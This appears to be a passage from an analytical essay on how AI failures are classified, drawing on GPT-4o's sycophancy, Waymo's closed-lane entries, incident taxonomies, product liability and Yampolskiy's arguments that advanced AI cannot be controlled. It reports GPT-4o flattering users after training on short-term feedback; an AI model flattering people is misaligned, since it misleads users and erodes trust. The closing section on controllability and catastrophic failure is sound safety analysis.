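This seems to be misspecification, though one could call it misdesign because the Model Spec was adequate and the training did not produce a model that met it. The training and the decision to release were guided by rewards and tests that expressed badly what the company wanted. A better training method with the same rewards would probably have produced a model that was better at flattery. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (Willison, 2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". This resembles the chatbot company that asks customers how satisfied they are but never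 asks again after they have put money into the business.

The repairs are weaker evidence about the cause than they seem. Before restoring the old model, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with each conversation, to reduce the harm quickly. A hacker who compared the prompts claimed to have found changes that could have caused the flattery. But a prompt can restrain behaviour that training produced, so even if the new prompt helped, that would not show that the old one caused the problem.

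### Waymo's "and/or"

On 5 November 2026, three Waymo driverless taxis drove into an active construction closure on a freeway near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to get past police cars that were holding back traffic. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) reports that California's Department of Motor Vehicles called Waymo's driverless cars an "imminent hazard" and barred them from the state's freeways. Waymo paused its freeway rides elsewhere too.

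In July Waymo filed a safety recall with NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, over similar earlier incidents. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six cars that passed closure signs and entered construction zones in Phoenix in April, and seven that drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo had put new software on all the affected cars by 29 June.

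The entries resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) counts eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo had installed another update on 6 November to keep its cars away from closed lanes, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The autumn entries caused no collisions or injuries.

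A taxi should stay out of a closed lane, but it is less clear whether Waymo's taxis were in their intended operating conditions when they entered closed lanes. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo attributed the entries to unusual circumstances, which might include oddly placed cones. Still, it is hard to treat closures as outside the intended conditions, because Waymo was selling freeway rides, roadworks are common on freeways, and there were at least 24 entries in seven months.

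Seven cars drove through the cones on a single day in May, and Waymo estimated that all 3,871 cars in the July recall had the defect. The fault was therefore in something the cars shared.

Beyond that point the public record gives out. Waymo explained the spring entries by saying that the cars gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. The space on the form for the cause is blank. The two explanations lead to different verdicts:

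- If the software did not recognise the closure, the fault was in its perception. That is misdesign, provided that a better design was available.
- If it recognised the closure and drove in anyway to avoid something else, its priorities were wrong. That is misspecification if the engineers had chosen those priorities, and misdesign if they had chosen better ones that the software did not carry out.

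Waymo's summer update was meant to improve both recognition and priorities, so the entries that continued after it do not show which explanation was right. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the regulator thought earlier measures had not fixed the problem. The autumn entries may also have had a different cause from the spring ones. The most useful evidence would be a log showing whether the software had marked the lane as closed before the car entered it. Waymo may well have such logs, but nobody outside the company can settle the question without them.

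A second recall Waymo filed the same day is a little easier to interpret. It followed a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly blocked its view. If the car moved because it could no longer detect the signal, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software stopped using what it had already observed.

### Seven collisions and one county road

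In all these cases, some part or rule was plainly wrong once people found it. A hypothetical case about a navigation app is harder to judge, because every part follows its rule.

Suppose the app sends drivers round collisions. Its developers know that a diversion can overload a small road, so they cap the traffic diverted for each collision at what the road can carry. One icy day, seven collisions happen within half an hour on the road down from a ski resort. The shortest way round is a county road that can take 400 vehicles an hour. The app applies the cap to each collision separately, so it can send up to 7 × 400 = 2,800 vehicles an hour onto that road.

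Over two hours, the app sends 5,000 vehicles down the county road. Phones have no reception there, so they can't report the jam, and the app keeps recommending the route. Hundreds of people spend the night in their cars in the snow.

The drivers used the app properly, and no copy of it was broken. Whether the design or the specification was at fault depends on what the developers required. If they required the app never to overload a road, the requirement was good but counting collisions one at a time was a bad way to meet it, so the failure is misdesign. If they required that no single collision divert more traffic onto a road than the road can carry, the app met the requirement, and the failure is misspecification.

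Quite possibly nobody wrote down either requirement, and an engineer programmed the check directly while thinking about a single collision. There may then be no fact about which requirement the developers had in mind, and an investigator can at best ask what they would have accepted beforehand. No developer would have agreed to send 2,800 vehicles an hour down a road built for 400, so an adequate requirement covers the total number of vehicles, and the failure counts as misdesign. This is slightly artificial because it credits the developers with a requirement they never considered.

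The purpose was at least partly achievable, since adding up the diversions is easy. Preventing every jam would be much harder, because the figure of 400 may hold only for a clear road, and drivers without the app also use the road.

### Looking for the part that did it

A natural way to find a faulty part is to ask whether the harm would have happened without it, which lawyers call the "but-for" test. Applied to the traffic jam, the test gives the strange result that none of the seven collisions caused it. If any one of them had not happened, the other six would still have allowed 2,400 vehicles an hour onto the county road, enough to jam it.

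Ko (2026), in *From Concepts to Actual Causes*, applies a more careful definition, from the computer scientist Joseph Halpern, to the problem of finding faults inside AI models that control robots. Roughly, a set of factors is an *actual cause* of a harm if it meets three conditions:

- The factors and the harm really occurred.
- The harm would not have occurred if those factors had been different, perhaps while certain other factors stayed as they actually were.
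- No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

Each factor in such a set also has a degree of responsibility, 1/*k*, where *k* is the smallest number of factors that one has to change or hold fixed before the harm depends on that factor.

The county road can take the 400 vehicles an hour diverted by one collision but not the 800 diverted by two, so preventing the jam would have required removing six of the seven collisions. On this definition, any six collisions together are therefore an actual cause, and each collision has a responsibility of 1/6. The rule for counting collisions has a responsibility of 1, because changing only that rule, to limit diverted traffic to 400 vehicles an hour, would have prevented the jam.

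But other factors have the same score as the counting rule. If the road from the resort had been free of ice, there might have been no collisions. If the county road had had a phone mast, the app might have detected the jam in time. Knowing the causes isn't enough to decide which of them should have been different. We call the counting rule the fault, rather than the weather, because the app was supposed to protect small roads. "Responsibility" in this calculation measures causal importance, not blame.

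Ko's example shows how a simple test can miss a fault. A robot moves at 1 metre a second towards a person 2 metres away, and an incident occurs if it comes within 0.3 metres of them. One component detects the person and sends a signal to brake, but a suppressor blocks the brake while the robot is working on a task. A third component, the drive, speeds the robot up whenever it falls below 1 metre a second. The suppressor is on throughout, so the robot never slows down, and the incident occurs after 1.7 seconds.

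An engineer who suspects the suppressor might replay the incident with it switched off. The brake then slows the robot by 2 metres per second every second, but the drive accelerates it by 4 × (1 − *v*), where *v* is the robot's speed. The two balance when *v* is 0.5, so the robot continues at half speed and still comes too close after 3.3 seconds. The but-for test would therefore not count the suppressor as a cause, although it had blocked the brake in the original incident.

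Under Halpern's definition, the suppressor is an actual cause. The drive was idle in the original incident because the robot never slowed down. If the engineer replays the incident with the suppressor off and keeps the drive idle, the robot stops in time. The suppressor's responsibility is 1/2, since one component has to change and another has to stay fixed. Repairing the robot still means changing both the suppressor and the drive, but an engineer reading a log of the original incident would have no reason to look at the drive, because it was idle.

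Ko argues that current methods for looking inside models would give conflicting answers even about this small robot, because they tend to examine one moment at a time or ignore components that can take over from one another. The argument rests on a toy example and assumes that investigators can replay an incident exactly in an accurate simulator. A real model may have millions of components. By testing a model on many cases, an investigator can often show that the model as a whole has a fault without being able to say which part produced a particular failure.

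### Why "the system failed" is a poor defence

When a system fails, its designers may also be at fault, because they may have owed users more testing, a backup or a warning. Companies sometimes explain an accident by saying that the system failed, as if that cleared the designers, but this explanation, even if true, only identifies where the failure occurred.

Uber knew that its system was experimental and would make mistakes. The NTSB reasoned that the danger therefore depended on what other safeguards could keep a mistake from injuring someone. Uber deactivated the Volvo's built-in collision warning and automatic emergency braking without fully replacing what they did, and relied on one operator whom it did not supervise effectively. It may have had good reasons for not letting two systems brake the same car, but it then needed to replace the protection it had removed. Designers who expect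 a part to fail more often have a greater duty to protect the people it could hurt.

The same reasoning applies to malfunctions in the narrow sense. No engineer can prevent every wrong server setting, so Anthropic is easier to excuse for having the faults than for taking weeks to recognise them. OpenAI called its decision to release the GPT-4o update "the wrong call". Its testers had warned that something was wrong, though they could not say exactly what.

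As with the car's loose belt, how much designers should do to prevent a failure depends on the risk and the cost of a safeguard. By that standard, the developers of the navigation app did too little. They could hardly have foreseen seven collisions in half an hour, but they could have found the mistake by simulating just two, which are quite likely on the same icy road. In that simulation, the app would have sent 800 vehicles an hour onto the county road.

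The designers' duty does not remove anyone else's. Uber's operator should have been watching the road, and the company should have expected that people who supervise a machine for hours will stop watching. The NTSB included both failures in its account. By regulation it does not assign fault or blame, and American law forbids using its reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. Prosecutors in Tempe brought no criminal charges against Uber, which settled soon after the crash, according to Streetsblog USA (2019).

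### Bad copies and bad designs in law

AI systems are not legal persons, so the law has to hold someone else responsible for what they do. Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent*, argue that existing law can already do this, since it regularly holds companies responsible for their employees and for contracts that their software makes. They also report that American courts used to treat software as information or a service, so a person harmed by it had to prove negligence by tracing the harm to a particular human error. In recent AI cases, courts have begun to ask the questions they ask about products, such as whether the design was safe for foreseeable uses.

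Product law distinguishes copies from types much as philosophers do. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), an influential summary of American law, a product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care. It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and not using that alternative makes the product not reasonably safe. Inadequate instructions or warnings can also make a product defective.

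A manufacturing defect is close to malfunction in the narrow sense, at least if the product was faulty when it was sold. The test for a design defect resembles the question Floridi and colleagues ask about side effects, whether a comparable product could have avoided them. Misspecification has no legal category of its own. Someone injured because a car's makers chose the wrong priorities would have to argue that the design was defective, just as if the engineers had implemented the right priorities badly. Courts can ignore the difference because the injury is the same and so, usually, is the company that has to pay, but the engineers need to know which mistake was made in order to know what to change.

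An injured person has to prove different things depending on whether the product was a bad copy or a bad design. A claimant can prove a manufacturing defect by showing that the product departed from its design. To prove a design defect, the claimant normally has to show that a reasonable alternative existed, which is difficult for an outsider if the design is a trained model.

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, makes some of this easier. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, whether the defect is in one copy or the whole type. The claimant normally has to prove the defect, but under Article 10 a court must presume one if the claimant shows that an "obvious malfunction"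 caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use or under ordinary circumstances. The directive's preamble gives the example of an exploding glass bottle. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

"Malfunction" has its broad, everyday meaning here, closer to Baker's definition than to the narrow one. The person cut by the glass doesn't need to know whether this bottle had a crack or the whole design was too thin. If a driverless car in Europe drove through a line of cones and hit a worker, the worker could argue that the malfunction was obvious without resolving an "and/or" like Waymo's.

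The presumption is less helpful when a system appears to be working. In the hospital story, nobody can tell from the list alone that the woman in nineteenth place should have been second. A chatbot that flatters a man into a dangerous decision wouldn't seem to him to be malfunctioning either. Another part of Article 10 may help such claimants by requiring a court to presume a defect if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The woman's lawyers would still need evidence that the model was probably defective, such as a test showing that it often ranks patients with low oxygen too far down the list.

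## What incident taxonomies record and what they should record

People who keep databases of AI incidents have to sort hundreds of them, often with little information beyond newspaper reports, so that others can count them and see which kinds are becoming more common. Their classification schemes use the word "malfunction" in several ways, and some avoid it. The hospital story is a fair test of these schemes because the harm is the same in all three versions and the cause is known: a bad memory chip in the first, a cost label in the second, and discarded oxygen readings in the third.

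### "Malfunction" in official definitions

*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the "development, use or malfunction of one or more AI systems" leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly have led to such harm is an AI hazard. If a nurse had noticed how ill the woman looked and moved her up the queue, the same fault would have been a hazard.

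All three versions of the story are incidents under this definition, but only the bad chip is clearly a malfunction. The cost label could come under "development", because that is when the developers chose it, or under "use", because that is when it hurt somebody. The same goes for the oxygen readings. This ambiguity matters for working out what share of incidents were malfunctions, but not for deciding whether something is an incident, which is what the definition is for.

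The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. The Act defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that leads to a death or another listed grave harm, but it does not define "malfunctioning". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) suggests that the term can mean either "any function of the AI system not performing as intended" or a failure to reach the performance that the provider stated in its technical documentation.

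The server with the bad chip malfunctions in both senses. The cost model is harder to classify. If the documentation specifies accurate predictions of cost, the model meets it. Whether the model performs "as intended" depends on which intention counts, since the developers intended both to rank patients by urgency and to predict cost. The Commission seems to favour the broad reading. Its examples of incidents or malfunctions include misclassifications, and it describes a system that wrongly classes a patient as low risk, so that a doctor misses a condition. The broad reading is sensible for an early warning system, but it makes "malfunction" cover all three failures without distinguishing them.

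A hospital's ranking model may well be a medical device, and for medical devices the AI Act limits these reports to breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Injuries fall mainly under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has more terms for what can go wrong. Its definition of an incident, as quoted by the European Commission, includes malfunction, deterioration, "use-error due to ergonomic features", inadequate information from the manufacturer and "any undesirable side-effect". An undesirable side-effect is close to what Floridi and colleagues call misfunction. Inadequate information would cover the car manual that never told the driver to buy unleaded petrol.

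None of this has had much effect yet. The notice that accompanied the draft, the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025), gave August 2026 as the start date for the reporting rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then amended the Act. According to the National Law Review, many obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's alert, lists the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III among the parts that apply to stand-alone systems from the 2027 date. Those sections include the rules on which systems count as high-risk, so a duty to report incidents with such systems can have little effect before then, even if it formally starts earlier.

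Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report, and the amendment did not change their timetable. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be.

The international safety reports use "malfunction" most broadly. The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) put products that don't work properly, bias, and loss of control under "risks from malfunctions". The 2026 edition still lists loss of control there. The heading sits beside headings for malicious use and systemic risks such as job loss, so it covers harms that nobody was trying to cause. All three versions of the hospital story belong under it.

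### Boxes for causes

Such definitions determine which incidents enter a database. Other schemes try to record why an incident happened. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) proposes a 29-item form for the OECD, with seven compulsory items. One compulsory item is how the AI system was related to the incident. The person reporting can tick several answers, including "direct cause", "contributing factor", "failure to act" and "human error".

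Somebody reporting the bad chip would tick "direct cause", which covers a "malfunction or erroneous output". Both "direct cause" and "human error" fit the cost model, because ranking the woman nineteenth was an erroneous output and "human error" includes mistakes by developers after which the AI "may function as intended". The discarded readings get the same two ticks. If everybody ticks every answer that applies, the form can separate a broken copy from a bad type, but not misdesign from misspecification.

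The form also classes developers' errors as "indirect" involvement, along with the mistake of a driver who stops a car from swerving out of danger. That seems wrong for the cost model, which did exactly what its developers trained it to do. The form has optional boxes for problems with the training data or the model, each with space to explain. A careful reporter could describe the cost label there, but someone would have to read and sort the explanations before counting them.

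The AI Risk Repository at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) does not use the word "malfunction". Its causal taxonomy classifies risks by whether a human or an AI caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. It was made to sort risks described in publications, and it separates deliberate attacks from accidents well enough, but it is little help with the hospital case. A coder who considers the ranking would answer "AI, unintentional, after deployment" for all three versions, while one who considers the meeting where the developers chose cost as the label would answer "human, unintentional, before deployment" for version two. Even "unintentional" is debatable, since the developers chose the label on purpose and only its effect was a surprise.

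The Responsible AI Collaborative's AI Incident Database uses a scheme called GMF, for goals, methods and failures. Perset and colleagues describe it as 18 criteria covering what the system was for, what technology it used and what caused the failure. Pittaras and McGregor, who published the scheme in 2022, distinguish known causes from possible ones, because outsiders seldom know exactly why a system failed. That distinction is an advantage over a plain tick-box, as is the field for goals, since nobody can recognise a misspecification without knowing what the system was for. However, the failures in the scheme are technical. A model that predicts cost very accurately has no technical failure in the usual sense, so a coder would have to pick the nearest label.

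### When AI products do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) come closest to a taxonomy of the failures themselves. They complain that critics of AI usually assume the products work and worry about the consequences, when many products don't work at all. From a collection of more than 800 incidents and controversies, they kept 283, dating from 2012 to 2021, in which the technology was claimed to be AI or data-driven and its failure had caused the harm.

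They first tried to define "functionality" and found three definitions wanting. Fitness for the intended use is incomplete because some intended uses are impossible. Living up to the seller's claims is incomplete because the seller may have chosen a specification that doesn't solve the problem. Meeting the expectations of everyone affected is too broad, because it brings in every ethical complaint about AI. The first two objections are, in effect, the cases of the feng shui mirror and the cost label. Raji and colleagues therefore classified failures instead, in four groups:

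- **Impossible tasks.** Some are conceptually impossible, such as telling from a face whether somebody is a criminal. Others are practically impossible, such as predicting crime from police records that reflect where the police have been looking.
- **Engineering failures.** These include bad design, bad implementation and missing safety features. Nest Labs recalled a smoke and carbon monoxide detector that users could silence with a wave of the hand, because other movements could switch it off too.
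- **Failures after deployment.** The system meets conditions, attacks or uses that its makers had not planned for. In one year, police in Las Vegas used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches.
- **Failures of communication.** The seller exaggerates what a product can do, or sells it for a purpose it can't reliably serve. Amazon said that police should set its face-matching product to at least 95 per cent confidence, but its publicity used 80 or 85 per cent, and the advice to change the setting was in manuals that users did not read.

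The last group is a valuable addition. Houkes and Vermaas would recognise the Amazon case as a use plan that the designers communicated badly, and neither the OECD's form nor the MIT taxonomy has an obvious category for it.

The engineering group is less useful for separating misdesign from misspecification. Raji and colleagues describe a design failure as one in which a model's "design specifications" do not suit the task, and their examples of design choices include which variable to predict and how to process the training data. The cost label is a choice of variable and discarding the oxygen readings is a choice about processing data, so both would be design failures. One could also call the discarded readings bad implementation, which is how Raji and colleagues classify an Idaho formula for disability benefits. Its makers had to throw out two-thirds of their records because of errors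 and built the formula on the rest.

The taxonomy by Raji and colleagues has no category for a bad chip. They looked for failures connected to the artifact itself and set aside failures of the surrounding infrastructure, which is probably where they would put a faulty server. This is reasonable for a paper about products that never worked, but anyone using the taxonomy to sort all AI incidents would have to put the recent faults in Anthropic's servers in a category meant for something else.

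Conceptually impossible tasks closely resemble phantom functions. People build and buy systems to detect criminality from faces, just as they make and hang mirrors to deflect qi, but no such system or mirror has ever worked. In both cases, inspecting the individual item is pointless. A mirror mostly disappoints its owner, whereas a face scanner harms people who never chose it and can't easily show that it is worthless.

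Raji and colleagues note that a task may be practically impossible for one group of developers but possible for another with better data. An incident record that calls a task impossible should therefore give the date of that judgement and the reason for it. A judgement made in 2022 may have rested on the limits of the models of the time, and so may no longer hold. If the task was impossible because crime reports were missing, better models would not change that.

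The three kinds of failure that this account began with also don't cover impossible tasks. A police force that asks for a detector of criminal faces has stated exactly what it wants, so the requirement isn't misspecified. It seems unfair to blame the design when no design could do better. Calling the specification inadequate because nobody can meet it would teach the engineers nothing, since there is no better wording to find. It is clearer to record that the purpose was unattainable, and the remedy is to withdraw the product.

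### Unintended and foreseeable

Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, objects to how the 2025 edition of the international safety report introduces malfunctions. The report warns of serious risks "even when users have no intention to cause harm", and Dobbe asks whose intentions matter. Ordinary users can't be expected to spot a fault built into a system. Once developers know that a kind of malfunction occurs, they can foresee it, and preventing it is their job. Dobbe argues that the report's reference to users' intentions could seem to place responsibility on the people least able to carry it. Researchers call someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car designed to take the impact.

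One could reply that the report uses "unintended" to distinguish these harms from fraud and cyberattacks, which need different defences, and not to settle who is responsible. A harm can be both unintended and foreseeable, as when a builder leaves a hole uncovered in a pavement, and the law of negligence exists largely for such cases. The report also discusses at length how to reduce the risks, and recommends the approach Dobbe favours, system safety, which looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, people and organisations. Dobbe welcomes that part, though he thinks it belonged in the summary.

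The reply is right about the logic, and nothing in the quoted sentence excuses developers. But Dobbe's concern is reasonable when a phrase from a report becomes a checkbox on a form. Nearly every failure discussed here was unintended, so ticking "unintentional" conveys very little and may sound like an excuse. It would be more useful to record what each party knew or could have found out beforehand. For GPT-4o's flattery, that would include the testers' warnings.

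Dobbe also warns against equating reliability with safety. A very accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can still fly safely because they get new measurements and know what to do in a storm. An incident record that covered only the model would miss the cause of the persecution, and would count a wrong forecast as a failure even when it caused no harm. The crash in Tempe is another reason to examine the safeguards around the software as well as the software itself.

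### Whether two coders would agree

A count of causes is of little use if another person would have sorted the same reports differently. Raji and colleagues divided their 283 cases among themselves and revised the categories in meetings while sorting. That is a good way to develop a taxonomy, but it doesn't test whether people would apply the categories consistently. They give no figure for how often two people working alone would put a case in the same category.

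The percentage of reports on which coders agree can overstate how reliable their labels are, because some agreement happens by chance. Suppose two coders read the same 100 reports, and each labels 80 as misdesign and 20 as misspecification. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on about 68 reports (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). If they agree on 76, they are only a quarter of the way from chance to perfect agreement, which is a Cohen's kappa of (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

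Scores for causes are likely to be low. The AI judges in the study of model specifications by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues agreed only moderately, even though they had both the rules and the answers. Someone coding a newspaper report usually has neither the specification nor the logs. Outsiders can explain the crash in Tempe because a public agency investigated it, but they cannot explain Waymo's spring entries into closed lanes from the public record. A coder choosing between misdesign and misspecification for Waymo would be guessing, and the guess would look the same in the statistics as the finding about Tempe.

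### A record with separate fields

Many of these problems come from asking one category to do several jobs. "Malfunction" may describe what the system did, say which standard it missed, locate the fault or hint at who is to blame. A better record would keep these apart, in six fields:

1. **Observed behaviour:** what the system did, in words that people who disagree about the cause could all accept.
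2. **Standard breached:** what it should have done, and whose standard that is.
3. **Place of failure:** the purpose, the specification, the design or training, the particular copy, the instructions given to users, the use, or the organisation around the system. "Unknown" and "none found" are also answers.
4. **Supporting evidence:** the tests, logs or documents that point to that place.
5. **Confidence:** how strongly the evidence supports it.
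6. **Responsible parties:** who should have prevented the failure or limited the harm, and what they knew.

The record includes a "none found" option because even an excellent model misranks some patients. If a record names more than one place of failure, each needs its own evidence and confidence rating. The Tempe crash would have at least three entries, for the inattentive operator, the tracking method and the braking rule.

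In all three versions of the hospital case, the first field records that the model ranked a woman with a blood oxygen level of 84 per cent nineteenth, and that she waited four hours. The other fields differ between versions once somebody has investigated.

| | Bad chip | Cost label | Discarded readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard breached | The released model's own ranking, which put her second | The hospital's wish to see urgent patients first | The developers' specification, based on nurses' marks |
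| Place of failure | One installed copy | Specification | Design |
| Supporting evidence | The other three servers rank her second, and a memory test finds the fault | All four servers agree, the model predicts cost well, and the project notes name cost as the label | All four servers agree, the model does badly on patients with low oxygen, and the loading program drops the readings |
| Confidence | High | Medium until somebody trains a model on a better label and it ranks her higher | High |
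| Responsible parties | Perhaps the chip's maker, technicians who ignored a warning, or developers who included no check of the weights | The developers, or the hospital's managers if the manual said that the score predicts cost | The developers, who could have tested the model on patients with low oxygen |

Nobody could complete this table on the first morning. The record would give the behaviour and the hospital's standard, and mark the place of failure "unknown". Most reports will start this way. Under the AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within 10 days if somebody has died and two days for some of the widest harms, and it may send an incomplete report first. The record should therefore make the place of failure easy to revise and date each revision, so that a researcher can tell a late finding from an early guess.

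Recording confidence also improves the totals. Suppose ten reports each look 60 per cent likely to be misdesign and 40 per cent likely to be misspecification, with no chance of both. A database that keeps only the more likely label will show ten cases of misdesign and none of misspecification. Adding up the probabilities gives an expected six cases of misdesign and four of misspecification. The probabilities will be rough, but rounding them all in the same direction distorts the totals more.

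### Contested causes and missing logs

People will dispute the causes, as Avižienis and colleagues accepted, which is a good reason to separate the fields. The hospital and the developers may never agree on whether predicting cost was a reasonable choice, but both can accept that the woman waited four hours and that the model was trained on cost. The record can then include both views about the standard and name who holds each. It shouldn't reduce the dispute to a single ticked box.

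A harder problem is that companies hold most of the evidence. The AI Act partly addresses this for regulators by requiring a provider to investigate a serious incident and to tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The European Commission's examples of such alterations include software updates, replaced hardware, changed settings, overwritten training data and modified logs. Even an honest repair can destroy evidence. If the technician in version one swaps the chip and reloads the weights immediately, the outputs of all four servers will match again and the best evidence of a malfunction will be gone. The technician should take the server out of service and keep a copy of its weights.

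Public databases cannot compel companies to release their logs, but they can record a cause as "unknown" and name who has the logs. A long list of unknowns beside one company's name would show legislators what to ask for. Companies that fill in their own records will be tempted to blame how customers used the product, so a database should show each submitter's connection to the incident next to the cause they give. The OECD's form already requires submitters to state this connection.

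Longer forms may also mean fewer reports, which is presumably why the OECD made only seven of its 29 items compulsory. A first report could require just the behaviour, the harm and the source, and leave the rest for later. We don't yet know whether coders would agree more often on six fields than on one category. Two people could easily test this by filling in the same hundred records separately before anyone publishes totals.

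The most serious objection is that harms can be counted without a theory of function. A death counts the same whether a faulty chip or a bad training label caused it, and a government deciding whether hospitals should use ranking models may care only about how many patients the models harm. The objection is right for that purpose, and a database that recorded harms well and left causes blank would be better than one full of invented causes.

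But somebody has to decide which harms to count. The European Commission uses the but-for test to decide whether an AI failure caused a harm. Applying that test to the woman in the waiting room means saying what the model would have done if it had not failed, which requires a view of what it was supposed to do. Raji and colleagues had to make a similar judgement to narrow more than 800 cases to 283. A count of harms can also show that ranking models are hurting patients without showing whether the remedy is better servers, different labels or a change to the loading program.

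## What failures show about whether AI can be controlled

People use records of AI incidents to argue about whether anyone can control AI at all, and the answer depends partly on what they mean by control. The word covers at least four abilities: to *direct* a system to do what people want, to *predict* what it will do, to *stop* it before it does serious harm, and to *correct* how it behaves afterwards.

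A system may allow some of these four without the others. For example, people can predict what a lit firework will do but can't stop it, while the operator of a lottery machine can stop it at any moment but should not be able to predict the numbers. Definitions of control tend to favour some of the four. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) defines it as the power to influence a system to get the outcomes one wants, which is mostly directing. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes it as the capacity to understand, monitor, constrain and interrupt AI, which is closer to predicting and stopping.

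### What each failure puts in doubt

A malfunction mainly makes a system harder to predict. If a faulty chip alters the weights on one of a hospital's four servers, the hospital can no longer predict that server's behaviour from the other three. It can still stop the system by switching the server off and correct it by replacing the chip. A malfunction is far more dangerous when it breaks the part people rely on to stop the system, such as a brake.

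Misdesign casts doubt on people's ability to direct a system. The developers who discarded the oxygen readings knew what urgency was but still didn't get a model that ranked patients by it. Once found, such a fault may be easy to predict because every copy has it, but correcting it means changing the design and replacing all the copies. The correction may also fail. Waymo's cars still entered closed freeway lanes after two software updates, whatever the original fault was.

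Misspecification is different because the system may do exactly what it was trained to do. The model trained on cost did, so its developers could direct it but gave it the wrong goal. Such failures raise doubts about whether people can specify what they want and notice in time when they have specified it badly. OpenAI was able to stop and correct the flattering version of GPT-4o, which it began withdrawing within days. The problem was harder to notice because the users who tried the update beforehand had liked it.

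Stopping an AI system depends on people as well as machines. In Tempe, Uber's self-driving software delayed braking, but an attentive operator would probably have had time to prevent the crash or make it less severe.

### From sixteen failures to a general law

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, argues that people cannot fully control advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016) lists sixteen failures, from the 1959 "General Problem Solver", which could not solve real problems, to a 2016 chatbot that became abusive on Twitter. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker generalise that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". *On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) cites reported failures as part of the evidence that AI cannot be controlled, along with impossibility results from mathematics and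 other fields. *Why They Disagree* (2025) gives a later version of the argument, in which guaranteeing permanent safety would mean writing the most complex software ever without a single bug and keeping it bug-free for a century or more.

The part of the argument that rests on past failures runs roughly like this:

1. Every complex system that people have built has failed sooner or later.
2. Advanced AI will therefore fail sooner or later.
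3. A single failure of advanced AI could be a catastrophe from which nobody recovers.
4. Control that allows such a catastrophe even once is not good enough.
5. Nobody can therefore control advanced AI well enough.

The first premise is close to true, though the list adds little support for it. Ten of the sixteen failures date from 2015 or 2016, just before the paper appeared. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker see an exponential trend in the list, but recent failures are also the easiest to remember and look up.

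Newer counts have a similar weakness. *The Watchtower Imperative* (2026) reports that the Stanford AI Index, a yearly survey, recorded 149 AI incidents in 2023, 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025. It takes the rise as a sign that companies are deploying AI faster than anyone can assure its safety, and says the true numbers are much higher. That may be right, but the counts aren't adjusted for how much people used AI. If use tripled from 2023 to 2025, incidents per use fell by about a fifth.

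The argument goes wrong because "fail" changes meaning between the second premise and the third. The failures on the list include a Go program that lost one game and an email tool that suggested unsuitable replies. We can safely predict that advanced AI will fail in some way, but to predict a catastrophe we have to show that some failures will be severe, that they will spread, and that people will be unable to stop them or recover. Sienicki and Sienicki, who take the risk of extinction seriously, insist that each of these steps needs its own evidence. The demand for software with no bugs is also too strong, since even a misspelt menu is a bug. The test should be whether any bug can lead to disaster despite the other safeguards.

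Even if the risk of a disaster is never zero, it does not follow that one will happen sooner or later. If a system has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe every year, the chance over a century is about 63 per cent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). But if engineers halve the risk every year, starting from 1 per cent, the total chance stays below 2 per cent however long the system runs. Halving it for ever is optimistic, and whether the risk falls at all depends on whether engineers can learn from small failures before a large one. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker argue that this would be impossible with superintelligent systems because there would be only one chance.

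The fourth premise is strict, but there is a reason for it. People accept imperfect safety in aircraft because a crash leaves others alive to improve the next design, whereas human extinction would leave no one. A reasonable person could still accept a tiny risk of extinction. Yampolskiy concludes that complete control, with 100 per cent certainty, is impossible, and one can accept that without knowing whether the remaining risk is one in ten or one in a billion.

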